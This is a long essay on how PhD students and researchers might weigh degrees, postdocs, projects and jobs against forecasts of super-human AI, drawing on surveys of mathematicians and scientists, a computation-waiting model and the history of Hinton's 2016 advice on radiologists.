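The survival model supports deciding separately whether to finish a degree and whether to take a postdoc. If a student has six months left and the median forecast for super-human AI is one year away, the chance of finishing first is 71%, and the student gets the whole degree for half a year's work. A three-year postdoc after that would end three and a half years from now, and the chance of completing it before super-human AI arrives is 9% with a one-year median and 82% with a 12-year median. So the student can reasonably finish the degree under almost any forecast, but the postdoc decision depends on when they expect super-human AI.

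Bessis also doubts academic careers for reasons that don't depend on super-human AI. He argues that outside fields such as engineering and biomedicine, universities hire professors mainly to teach undergraduates, and there is little demand for their research. Universities grew rapidly in the late twentieth century as student numbers rose, and he expects falling birth rates to reverse that growth. If he is right, a student might decide against the academic job market even with a median forecast of 2060 for super-human AI.

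Bessis thinks a student's technical training won't be wasted, because it changes how people think, and they will need that to work with whatever technology comes next. This is plausible while people still direct the research. He expects they will, and regards machines that surpass people in every way as too speculative to matter for the student's career. This assumes the answer to the student's question. He may be right that such machines are distant, but a student who takes the November forecasts seriously needs an argument that they are.

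### When the aim is a living

A student who mainly wants a good income should replace B with pay. Someone who starts a PhD gives up higher earnings now for the chance of higher earnings later. Imagine that a job pays $60,000 a year more than a doctoral stipend. Ignoring interest, and assuming that pay stops when AI arrives, a six-year PhD in a 40-year career has to raise later pay by these amounts to break even:

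- about $11,000 a year without AI;
- about $29,000 a year with a 12-year median;
- about $110,000 a year with a four-year median.

Money earned early also has an advantage over a qualification, because savings may keep their value after super-human AI arrives. This is the best argument for earning as much as possible now. In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, a note for his own PhD students, Andrews (2026) mentions this response without endorsing it. He says investments in skill will probably be irrelevant if models become better than people at all intellectual tasks, so students who have decided to stay in research should choose their skills for the cases in which that doesn't happen.

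Andrews is right about choices within a degree. If two skills take equally long to learn and would both become worthless when super-human AI arrives, they lose the same share of their expected value. S(t) cancels from the comparison, so the student can ignore it. It doesn't cancel when the choice is between a PhD and a salary, because the salary starts immediately. Andrews doesn't address that choice because he feels even less qualified to advise on it.

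*Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste of time* (Fore, 2025) reports that the former Google executive Jad Tarifi believes PhD students are "throwing away" years of their lives. The headline extends the argument to law and medicine, on the grounds that AI will have caught up by the time students graduate. But even if AI matches doctors' ability, a medical degree will still give its holder access to a paid job for as long as the law requires a human doctor.

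Pay could even rise before it falls. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd cited cash machines, which halved the number of staff a bank branch needed. Branches became cheaper to open, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose for 20 years until customers began to bank on their phones. Todd also described an economic model from Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold even after full AGI, then crash some years later once companies have fully adopted the technology.

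If anything like this happens, then for income, S(t) should be the chance that employers still want the person's work in year t, and that chance may stay high for years after super-human AI arrives. But new graduates could face a harder market than the average worker, because companies and universities can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. A PhD student who wants security should therefore look at how many people the field is hiring now and what a graduate could earn outside it.

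### When the aim is to understand something

For someone who wants to understand a subject, much of the reward comes during the work. A student who enjoys four years of number theory will still have enjoyed them if a machine proves the main theorem in the fifth. S(t) applies only to what the student hoped to gain at the end, such as being first or getting a job. At a one-year median, a long project might need to be 16 times as valuable to be worth starting for its results alone, but it could still be worth starting for the pleasure of working on it.

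People enjoy different parts of research, and AI may spoil some of them. The Computational Complexity blog post *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) answers a young reader who feared that science would lose its magic once machines were much better at solving problems. It says that some mathematicians like seeing new ideas, while others like asking good questions, teaching, or struggling with a proof and impressing their colleagues when it works. It advises embracing research but being ready to change direction.

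That was in February, when the blog compared AI to an early graduate student and predicted slow change. After the autumn's proofs, students who love seeing new ideas have more to look forward to than any earlier generation. Those who most enjoy struggling with a problem can still do that, as chess players do, but they will often know that a machine could supply the answer.

Bessis suggests asking whether you would still do the research if you didn't have to earn a living and had no social insecurities. This is a good test for this aim, but the question is hard to answer accurately before starting, because many people who love a subject find a PhD in it lonely and discouraging. A student would learn more from a few months as a research assistant than from the thought experiment, and that is a short commitment under any forecast.

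## Which research keeps its value as AI improves?

A researcher's effort can be wasted even if the project is finished well before super-human AI arrives, because weaker AI may have already made the same result easy to get. People who run large computer simulations have long faced a version of this problem. Computers used to improve so quickly that it was sometimes better to delay a calculation until a faster machine was available.

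### When waiting is faster

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, December 1999) calculates when a scientist would finish a computation sooner by waiting to buy a faster computer. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound. It assumes that the scientist has a fixed budget, buys one computer and keeps it until the calculation ends, and that the computers on sale double in speed every 18 months.

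Suppose the calculation would take N months on today's computer. A scientist who waits s months gets a computer 2^(s/18) times as fast, and finishes after this many months:

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

The first month of waiting shortens a calculation that would take N months today by about N × (ln 2)/18 months. Waiting leads to an earlier finish if this saving is more than a month, which happens when N is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26. For longer calculations, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, after which the calculation takes 26 months regardless of N. A 41-month calculation started a year from now will finish about three months sooner than if it had started today.

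At other rates of progress, the threshold is the doubling time divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. The table applies the formula to a project that would take five years at today's speed.

| Speed doubles every | Threshold for waiting | Best wait for the five-year project | Total time, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 26.0 months | 21.7 months | 47.7 months |
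| 7 months | 10.1 months | 18.0 months | 28.1 months |
| 4 months | 5.8 months | 13.5 months | 19.3 months |

METR estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, and Kokotajlo estimated this spring that it was doubling every four. If research speed doubled every four months, researchers would finish any project longer than about six months sooner by delaying it, and for a five-year project the best delay would be more than a year. But AI that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily finish a given project in half the time. The trend could also stop. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting calculation, points out that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

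Researchers also rent AI by the month, so they get each improvement when it comes out and never finish sooner by waiting. With a four-month doubling time, someone who started the five-year project today and always used the newest tools would finish in 14 months. But they would get very little done in the early months, so starting seven months later would delay the finish by only about one month. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether the researcher has something better to do with those seven months.

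### Sohl-Dickstein's tests for a project

Sohl-Dickstein tells researchers to make sure that a project will still be relevant when it ends. He warns against working hard for two years on something that would have taken three days if they had waited two years to start. For that to happen, AI would have to make the work about 240 times faster in two years, doubling the speed about every three months. He therefore recommends targeted projects in fairly large collaborations, which can finish before AI makes them irrelevant. He admits that this discourages open-ended exploration, which he finds horrifying.

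Sohl-Dickstein also asks whether simply using larger models, more data and more computing power will solve the problem first. Some researchers spent whole careers designing image-recognition features by hand, and larger models made those features irrelevant. He prefers methods that become more useful as AI improves. A chemist who writes rules for predicting how reactions will turn out would probably fail this test, but one who measures previously unmeasured reactions would pass, because better models could do more with the measurements.

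The test is better at ruling projects out than at finding safe ones. To call a project safe, a researcher has to predict what scale won't solve, and people have a poor record of doing that.

Sohl-Dickstein also thinks researchers should choose whatever has the greatest upside, because a cautious choice adds little safety if AI makes every career risky. As with Andrews's choice between two skills, a risk that is the same for two projects doesn't change which has the higher expected value. The advice matters only to people who would otherwise give up some expected value for certainty, because cautious choices now offer less of it.

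### How research differs from a computation

Unlike a computation, which has a fixed end, research often changes direction. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) describes an equation that the ecologist Rampal Etienne published in 2005 to test whether chance alone could explain the changing mix of tree species in a forest. For twenty years the equation took too much computation to use at scale, until Schwartz, the Harvard physicist, solved it with Claude in summer 2026. He found that the mix of species on Barro Colorado Island in Panama changes 4.5 times faster than the theory allows.

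James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, told him that many ecologists would be unimpressed. They had already observed, less precisely, that chance couldn't account for the changes, so they had the main conclusion years before the exact calculation. O'Dwyer then suggested subtracting the theory's prediction from the data and studying what was left, such as the effects of competition between species. That project is better than the original, and nobody would have found it by waiting for the computation to become easier.

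Doing research also teaches the researcher. Schwartz spent weeks writing code for one of his papers. Claude reproduced results from it in about twenty minutes and told him about a better algorithm. Zinner points out that those weeks may have helped Schwartz understand the calculation. A student who leaves that work to AI gets the same results, but may be worse at noticing errors in later ones.

Some results are also needed early. A safer way of building AI helps only if it is ready before companies build the dangerous version, and during an epidemic doctors can't wait two years for a cheaper estimate of how the disease spreads.

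The waiting calculation therefore applies best to problems with a fixed statement and a definite answer that nobody needs soon. Famous open problems in mathematics fit this description better than almost anything else in research.

### What happened in mathematics

In March 2026, an early-career mathematician wrote in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* that they had not yet seen AI solve any major open problem that many people had tried. By the summer, according to *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra, and OpenAI had announced AI solutions to ten major problems. The first Millennium Prize solution followed in September.

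In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks and proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been open for 167 years. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had estimated a month earlier that people and AI would prove it together in about 2050. An Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem independently for almost 12 years hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript around the time of the proof.

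In hindsight, almost anyone trying to prove the hypothesis would have lost little by waiting, but nobody could have worked that out beforehand. A mathematician who used Tao's estimate would have expected another 24 years, and so would have had no reason to stop.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, which a computer checked and confirmed to be correct before people understood the argument. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have begun writing a version that people can read. The proof settled whether the hypothesis is true, but most of the work of understanding why remains.

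In September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the real goal of mathematics is understanding. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called this a proxy for that goal and objected to companies using the problems as benchmarks. More than 7,200 mathematicians signed the statement within days, according to DeepTech.

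Even if understanding is the goal of mathematics, departments have mostly hired people for being the first to prove things. The German mathematician Moritz Kassmann said at the end of August that priority was still the main standard for appointments and promotions. Caring less about priority is safer for a medallist with a permanent job than for a postdoc who is looking for one.

### The survey of young mathematicians

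Dora Woodruff and two other MIT graduate students published a survey on 29 October that shows how worried this younger group is. They had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions. In all, 268 people answered anonymously, mostly graduate students and some postdocs.

On the survey's most widely reported question, about 70% of respondents said "the probability of you continuing in academic math" after the PhD or postdoc had gone down over the last couple of months, and 9% said it had gone up (Romero, 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*).

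The 70% figure counts every student whose chance of staying fell, whether from 95% to 90% or from 95% to 5%, so it doesn't mean that 70% were thinking of quitting, as headlines claimed. People who were upset about AI may also have been more likely to fill in the questionnaire and pass it on. But the other answers, given before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, suggest that the worry is serious. Of the respondents, 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated, while 76% thought AI would make a permanent job harder to get and 7% thought it would make one easier to get.

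Some respondents gave reasons in written answers that DeepTech describes. One compared a postdoc who costs $40,000 a year with $2,000 of AI use for a professor. If the university wants only proofs, the postdoc has to be 20 times as useful to justify the cost. Another described a visitor who agreed to work on a group's problem without AI, then emailed the group's leader a complete AI-written proof a few days later. Several people now avoid discussing their work in public or listing future directions at the end of a paper.

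The respondents' motives are harder to interpret. Their most common reasons for choosing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, and solving problems came third. This is close to what the Fields medallists say mathematics is for. Yet more than half said they would leave if the only work left were "proof digestion", which means understanding AI's proofs and explaining them to others.

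Perhaps they think understanding comes from finding the way oneself. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound, the respondent said, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley won't know why the bridge has to be there. Others objected, more practically, that no funder would support large numbers of young people to explain machines' proofs, and that AI would soon explain them too.

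Established mathematicians seem less gloomy, or did until the autumn. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes or describes more than 20 mathematicians from a summer gathering in Philadelphia. Many were optimistic, though the group also included incoming students. By October, one mathematician was warning in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) that "If we don't adapt, there's just no more math in 50 years."

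### Working scientists in other fields

Researchers in other fields haven't shown the same alarm. The Transmitter's *‘High risk, high reward’* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 300 early-career neuroscientists, which the neuroscience news site ran with Neuromatch, a nonprofit that teaches computational neuroscience. Students at all levels were still interested in academic careers.

The two surveys asked different questions, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. A mathematician who is less likely to stay than in July can still be interested in staying. But neuroscientists have some reason to feel safer, since much of their work needs animals, patients or microscopes.

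Plans to stay in academia can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Before the Exodus?* surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists soon after the United States began to change its science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points in six months, though their research hadn't become any less valuable. Students looking for a safe field should probably examine its funding as closely as its exposure to AI.

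This autumn, three AI companies studied how scientists use their products. All three have an interest in the results. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for corrections, checks or clarification after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise.

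OpenAI also surveyed about 250 of these scientists, who estimated that AI made them 1.9 times as fast. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that about 45% said the time they spent checking and correcting answers limited AI's value. The speed estimate is weak evidence, because the participants had signed up wanting to use AI and people are bad at judging their own productivity. The study's most quoted figure, that 98% expect AI to speed up discovery, is weaker still, because it records only expectations and nobody measured whether discoveries have sped up. *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that respondents had to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI and say when it would come with AI.

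Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. Scientists used Claude most for tasks it already did well and less for the problems they found hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). They may be avoiding tasks the current model does poorly, and they could start using the next model for them within months, so this pattern doesn't show that work on the hardest problems will keep its value.

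*AI in Science*, a Google study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), surveyed over 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent verifying AI output. When analysis gets easier, a laboratory has more ideas than it can test, so the people who can run the tests become more valuable.

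### Choosing questions

Many scientists expect people to keep choosing the research questions after AI does most of the work of answering them. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, thinks taste in problems will be the hardest ability to replace.

Schwartz's experience supports this for now. In three months he and Claude produced 36 draft papers in 18 fields, all of which he is still checking. Claude was good at finding connections between fields but poor at judging whether they mattered, and it tended towards old, much-cited debates. Zinner reports that in almost every project outside physics, the result became interesting only after an expert in the field helped steer it.

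*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study with a much larger group. It invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent papers to judge ideas that AI had developed from their own work, and 6,749 scientists gave ratings. Older kinds of model kept proposing similar ideas, while models that reason before answering explored more widely. But no model suggested without prompting that an effect might not exist, something human scientists do more freely.

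The same study gives a reason to doubt that this advantage will last. When AI models judged the ideas, they agreed only weakly with the experts. The researchers then trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. It predicted the ratings up to 27% better than the best existing models did, and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. If a small model can learn that much about scientific taste from 25,139 sets of ratings, a company with more data could presumably go further. (The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, so a model that learned their taste perfectly would learn that bias too.)

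Scientists already share this role with AI. In OpenAI's study, they asked ChatGPT to propose the question in about 23% of the messages about research ideas, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). In most of the others, they brought their own question or idea.

AI will probably learn to choose good research questions soonest in fields where results come back within hours, as they often do in AI research, because developers can train models on the outcomes. It may take much longer in fields where it takes ten years to find out whether a question was good.

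Choosing questions may be a poor basis for a career, even while people are better at it than AI. Once someone shares a good question, anyone with a strong model can try to answer it, and journals and hiring committees give most of the credit to whoever succeeds. The research group with the whiteboard had chosen a good question, but its visitor produced the proof. Unless universities start to reward good questions, researchers who are good at choosing them will have a reason to keep them secret.

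### Forming concepts and explaining results

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to move from owning theorems to understanding them, by interpreting what AI produces and fitting it into a shared body of knowledge. They want departments to hire people for their talks, discussions and joint work as well as their papers. This would make this interpretive role much more attractive to the survey's respondents, who judged it under current hiring rules.

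The evidence that people will stay ahead of AI at forming concepts is weak. Schwartz found that Claude couldn't help with deep conceptual questions, but his account covers only one physicist's experience over one summer. In March, mathematicians might have said that AI couldn't help solve famous problems, and by September they would have been wrong. Nobody has a good measure of concept formation, so people may get little warning before AI becomes good at it.

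Writing explanations looks even less secure, since language models already explain difficult material well. But nobody can delegate their own understanding. Even if AI writes a perfect account of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician still has to read it and think it through. Curious people will therefore have plenty to do, but they may not be paid for it.

The money available so far is small. In October the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $15 million to run workshops, check AI-assisted results and develop standards. One commenter on Tao's blog estimated that this would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

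### Experiments and data

The evidence for lasting value is strongest for experiments and data collection. The scientists in Google's survey already report a backlog of untested hypotheses, and even Sohl-Dickstein allows more time for robots to take over physical experiments than for AI to take over intellectual work.

The forest on Barro Colorado Island is an example, because a computation that ecologists had failed to do for twenty years became easy in one summer but would have been useless without records of which trees were growing there. Nobody can now count the trees of an earlier decade, and nobody will later be able to measure this winter's glaciers or record a language after its last speakers die. In these cases the subject of the research disappears while the researcher waits for better tools, so the waiting calculation leads to the wrong decision.

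Routine measurements are less likely to keep their value, because a robot can later repeat them more cheaply. A student who spends four years measuring the properties of alloys may gain little more than a head start. Better models might also predict some results well enough that nobody runs the experiment. And a laboratory can value its data highly without valuing the people who collect it, especially if AI chooses which experiments to run and a technician can carry them out.

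### Checking AI's work

People currently spend a lot of time checking AI's output, but how long they will keep doing so depends on what they are checking. A computer checked all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, which no person could have done. When AI writes a proof in a form that a computer can check, people already hardly need to check the logic, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means.

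A claim about a forest or a disease is harder to check. Claude often overrated results in Schwartz's own field, and he could tell when it did, but outside physics he needed people like O'Dwyer. This kind of checking takes an expert, and scientists usually become experts by doing the work they now hand to AI. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, fears that scientists who always take the quick answer will lose the ability to reason through hard problems. When he needs to understand something, he has AI ask him questions instead of answering them.

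Checking is also dull work, which senior people tend to pass down. Some of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey had received AI proofs to check from several professors. A postdoc who spends two years on this may do useful work but have little to show a hiring committee. Legal responsibility for a result, as in a clinical trial, is the part of checking most likely to last.

### Teaching

Mol argues that universities would still matter even if computers made most discoveries, because society would need people who can understand the answers, decide which questions matter and apply the findings. Without such people, a small educated elite with powerful computers would make claims that hardly anyone else could verify.

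Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, goes further and argues that mathematics is by definition a human practice, so it would end if people stopped doing it, however many theorems machines proved. That definition is reasonable, but a government that funds mathematics to get better engineering may not share it.

Teaching gives academics some protection, because undergraduates will need teachers even if AI proves the theorems. DeepTech thinks this demand will protect current graduate students and postdocs for a few years. It protects lecturers better than it protects people on research-only contracts, and it depends on students continuing to enrol. If the people who answered the MIT survey leave, and younger people hear why, classrooms could empty before AI teaches better than a good lecturer.

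Training researchers is harder than teaching undergraduates, because the usual exercises are now the tasks AI does best. Schwartz says he still doesn't know how to train graduate students. Many neuroscientists who answered a survey by The Transmitter wanted more training in computation and statistics, balanced with a traditional grounding in scientific method and critical thinking. The traditional part may well stay useful longer. Two years ago Schwartz would have recommended a Python course for engineers, but now considers it unnecessary.

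Laboratories may also need fewer trainees. Zinner cites an analysis of 41 million papers, which found that papers using AI had about two junior authors on average, compared with nearly three for other papers. Junior scientists who adopted AI also became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner. Most of the papers predate systems like ChatGPT, so the figures are weak evidence about a laboratory that works as Schwartz's now does. If the pattern holds, though, fewer junior scientists will get a place in a laboratory, and they will advance faster.

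### Research on AI itself

Sohl-Dickstein's strongest recommendation is to study AI. This work passes his test of benefiting from scale, because there is more to study as models become more capable. But particular findings can go out of date quickly. The observation in March that AI hadn't solved a major open problem was accurate at the time but obsolete within about six months. The models in Evans's study will soon be old too.

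Methods stay useful longer than findings. A test that researchers can rerun on each new model becomes more informative with each use, because the results show a trend. A technique for looking inside models keeps its value if it also works on the next design. A doctoral student in this area would do better to build such a test or technique than to spend three years documenting the weaknesses of one model.

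AI research is also the field that AI companies are trying hardest to automate. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, human work on AI will lose its advantage before human work on glaciers does. A researcher could still reasonably choose AI research, because safety research in particular may matter most in the years just before that happens. But AI research is probably one of the least secure fields, so it is a poor choice for someone who wants job security and believes AI is the one subject that will always need people.

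## What does it cost to plan for the wrong date?

A researcher might plan for super-human AI to arrive within a few years when it is decades away, or the reverse. The table shows what might follow from each plan.

| | AI arrives within about five years | AI takes twenty years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for early arrival | Short projects finish in time, and the researcher may influence how AI turns out | An abandoned degree, savings spent on a year or two of urgent work, skills never learned, and less credibility after a failed prediction |
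| Plan for late arrival | A half-finished project that AI makes obsolete, a qualification few employers need, and a missed chance to influence events | Long projects reach completion, and training pays off over a whole career |

Some of these losses are much easier to repair than others. A 25-year-old who leaves a doctorate in 2026 and sees in 2031 that super-human AI is still far off can start again at 30, with 37 years left before retirement. A 45-year-old who resigns a permanent post may never get another.

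A researcher who planned for decades and had only five years before super-human AI arrived has no time to correct the mistake, but may have lost less than it seems. If super-human AI makes a finished thesis nearly worthless, leaving one half-finished is no great loss. The permanent loss is the missed chance to influence events, which matters a lot to some researchers and hardly at all to others.

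### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the best-known career advice based on an AI forecast. He told a machine-learning conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Sutton and Bengio were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected.

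Several surveys suggest that predictions that AI will replace radiologists deter some medical students from the specialty. For *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (2019), Gong, Nugent and colleagues surveyed 322 students in March 2018. Only 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. One-sixth of the students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. That was only about 14 people, since 70 students still ranked it first, but Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology* reports the same fraction from a later survey.

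Other estimates vary with the question. About half of the 484 students in *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. A review of 21 studies, described in AuntMinnie's *Medical students concerned about AI's impact on radiology*, found 22%. "Less likely" is a weak test, because those who say it include students who were never going to become radiologists.

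The worry persisted in a newer Canadian survey of 401 students and residents, summarised on the blog of RT Medical, a radiology technology company. Of those drawn to radiology, 33% said AI discouraged them and 13% said it encouraged them. Students who believed AI would reduce demand for radiologists were half as likely to be interested in the field. A survey taken at one time can't establish the company's conclusion that this belief alone redirects careers, because students who dislike radiology may find it easier to believe that it has no future.

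Radiologists have done well since 2016. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiologist jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the technologists who run the scanners are also in short supply, with 600 more needed in the San Francisco Bay Area.

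The students who avoided radiology probably didn't cause the shortage of radiologists. RT Medical (2026) reports that 1,741 people applied for 1,241 first posts in diagnostic radiology this year, and programmes filled 97.6% of them. Applications have fallen 14% since 2023, but there are still about 1.4 applicants for each post, so when one student chose another specialty, someone else took the place. A student who believed the wrong forecast missed out on a very well-paid job but presumably became another kind of doctor, so the harm was fairly mild.

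If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, the harm would have been much greater. Radiology training takes five or six years, so the supply of new radiologists would have run out by about 2022, and restarting it would have taken another five or six years. At roughly a thousand posts a year, the country would now have about five thousand fewer radiologists. Instead, programmes have expanded. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) counts a record 1,478 posts across diagnostic and interventional radiology, 5% more than in 2025.

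### Reading scans and being a radiologist

Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis from his advice that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but whether to stop training radiologists also depends on what else they do, who pays them and how many scans patients need.

Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a study of three hospitals in 2012, which found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as overseeing scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI interpreted all the images instantly, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many cases (1/0.64). Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the number of cases grew by less than about 56%.

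Demand has grown that much before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists could read scans faster, and imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

The 36% figure doesn't apply to every radiologist. One of Mousa's readers pointed out that many now work from home, reading scans all day and rarely speaking to patients. Since reading scans is most of their work, their jobs probably depend more on rules that require a physician. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone.

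Hinton's prediction was also too early for image analysis itself. Most models that hospitals use look for one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital they weren't tested on. In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. That doesn't justify his advice, because image analysis is only one task in the job students were deciding whether to train for.

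### How far radiology is a guide

Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their work looked unusually easy to automate, so if they are thriving, other workers should feel safer. He calls this signal informative but imperfect.

Radiology is a useful guide to the effects of the past decade's AI. A chest X-ray model can't phone a surgeon, question a badly chosen scan or teach a trainee, which is why the other 64% of the job was safe from it. AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would threaten most of that 64% as well. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies doctors' labour markets, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the reassuring lesson holds as long as AI doesn't make the leap to AGI, so a student can't use radiology to argue that AGI won't affect jobs.

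Researchers also lack some of the protections radiologists have. No insurer requires a licensed person to sign a proof, and a mathematics department can't expect demand for theorems to rise 60% just because they have become easier to produce. Radiology is famous partly because the forecast failed so badly. Mousa mentions a much less protected job, content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

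The outlook is uncertain even for radiologists. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) cites an official projection of 5% growth in radiology jobs from 2024 to 2034, against 3% for all occupations. But the head of New York's public hospitals says AI could already replace a great many radiologists, a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes. The physician Wendie Berg warns in Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) that autonomous AI could greatly change what breast radiologists earn, because hospitals increasingly pay them by volume of work. Someone who starts training now will finish in about 2031 or 2032, and the past ten years are only a rough guide to the job market they will enter.

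### People who have changed course

The radiology surveys asked students about their intentions but didn't track what they later chose. Evidence about people who actually changed careers is mostly anecdotal. A resident physician writing in The New Republic knows "at least a few people" who picked other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

The accounts involving AGI are no stronger as evidence. titotal wrote that people were basing life decisions on the model behind *AI 2027*, but didn't count them. One person who heard Ord speak about broad timelines said the talk had probably sped up their thinking about an important life decision, but didn't say what the decision was or how it turned out. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the academics who moved to industry. His reasons include more influence over the future, but also better access to new problems, more resources and more money, so he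 might have moved anyway. These stories show that some people take forecasts into account, but not how many have left degrees over AGI or whether leaving was good for them.

The evidence about psychological effects is slightly better. In Gong's survey, 49% of the students who ranked radiology first said AI made them anxious about choosing it, and most of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey felt less motivated. Students can suffer from this even if they don't change their plans, by staying in a degree but working on it half-heartedly. Gong and colleagues found less anxiety among students who had spent more time in radiology and who felt they understood AI, so it may help to spend time with people who do the job.

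### Wealth or skills

Narayanan accepts that building wealth may make sense for people who expect AI to replace them soon. Many in Silicon Valley are doing this, and some joke about a "permanent underclass" of people who didn't get rich in time. But he warns that if AI instead amplifies what people can do, those who focused on building wealth will have missed the best years for learning.

Narayanan is right that this is a real loss, but it is only one possible outcome. Someone who spends the same years learning and then loses their income to AI would wish they had saved. His argument depends on replacement being unlikely soon, so it can't persuade anyone who disagrees with him about that.

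The lost years may also matter less than he suggests. A person who starts learning in 2029 instead of 2026 loses three years of using the skills, but will probably have better tools to learn with. The loss is worst for people who give up a position that is hard to get back, such as a place in a very good research group. Plenty of jobs also offer both money and skills, so his warning applies best to jobs that pay well but teach nothing.

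### Whether any option is safe

In *Advice for a (young) investigator*, Sohl-Dickstein argues for aiming for the greatest upside because "there is no safe option."

Suppose that without AI a secure job has a 95% chance of lasting ten years and an ambitious one has a 50% chance. If there is also a 50% chance that AI ends both, those chances fall to 47.5% and 25%, so the secure job is still nearly twice as likely to last. The shared risk halves both the value of safety and the chance of getting the ambitious job's reward, so it favours the ambitious job only if that reward comes sooner.

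The value of tenure is spread over thirty years, so if super-human AI arrives early, most of that value is lost. In spare slides at the end of the talk, Sohl-Dickstein asks academics whether they are in a holding pattern for a future career, and whether they would do something different if this were their last job. A postdoc enduring a dull project to get a professorship in 2034 should take those questions seriously.

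But some kinds of caution, such as saving a year's living expenses, become more valuable if AI disrupts the job market. Someone with children and no savings could agree with everything Sohl-Dickstein says about AGI and still be right to take the steadier salary for now.

### Regret and expected value

Ord told Wiblin in their July interview that planners often try to minimise regret when they should maximise impact. People imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work obsolete, so they avoid long projects. But a project that AI makes obsolete may still have been a good bet.

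Suppose a doctoral student in chemistry has a job offer in AI safety. She scores each outcome out of ten, based on what she cares about, and counts super-human AI as early if it arrives by the end of 2031.

| Choice | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the degree for the job | 8 | 5 |
| Stay | 2 | 10 |

She misses out on 6 points if she stays and AI comes early, and 5 if she leaves and it comes late. She should leave if she wants to minimize her largest possible regret. But that rule ignores probabilities, so under it she would leave even if early arrival had a one in a thousand chance. If she thinks the chance is one in three, leaving has an expected score of 6.0 and staying has 7.3, so she should stay. Leaving has the higher expected score only if the chance of early arrival is above 5/11, or about 45%.

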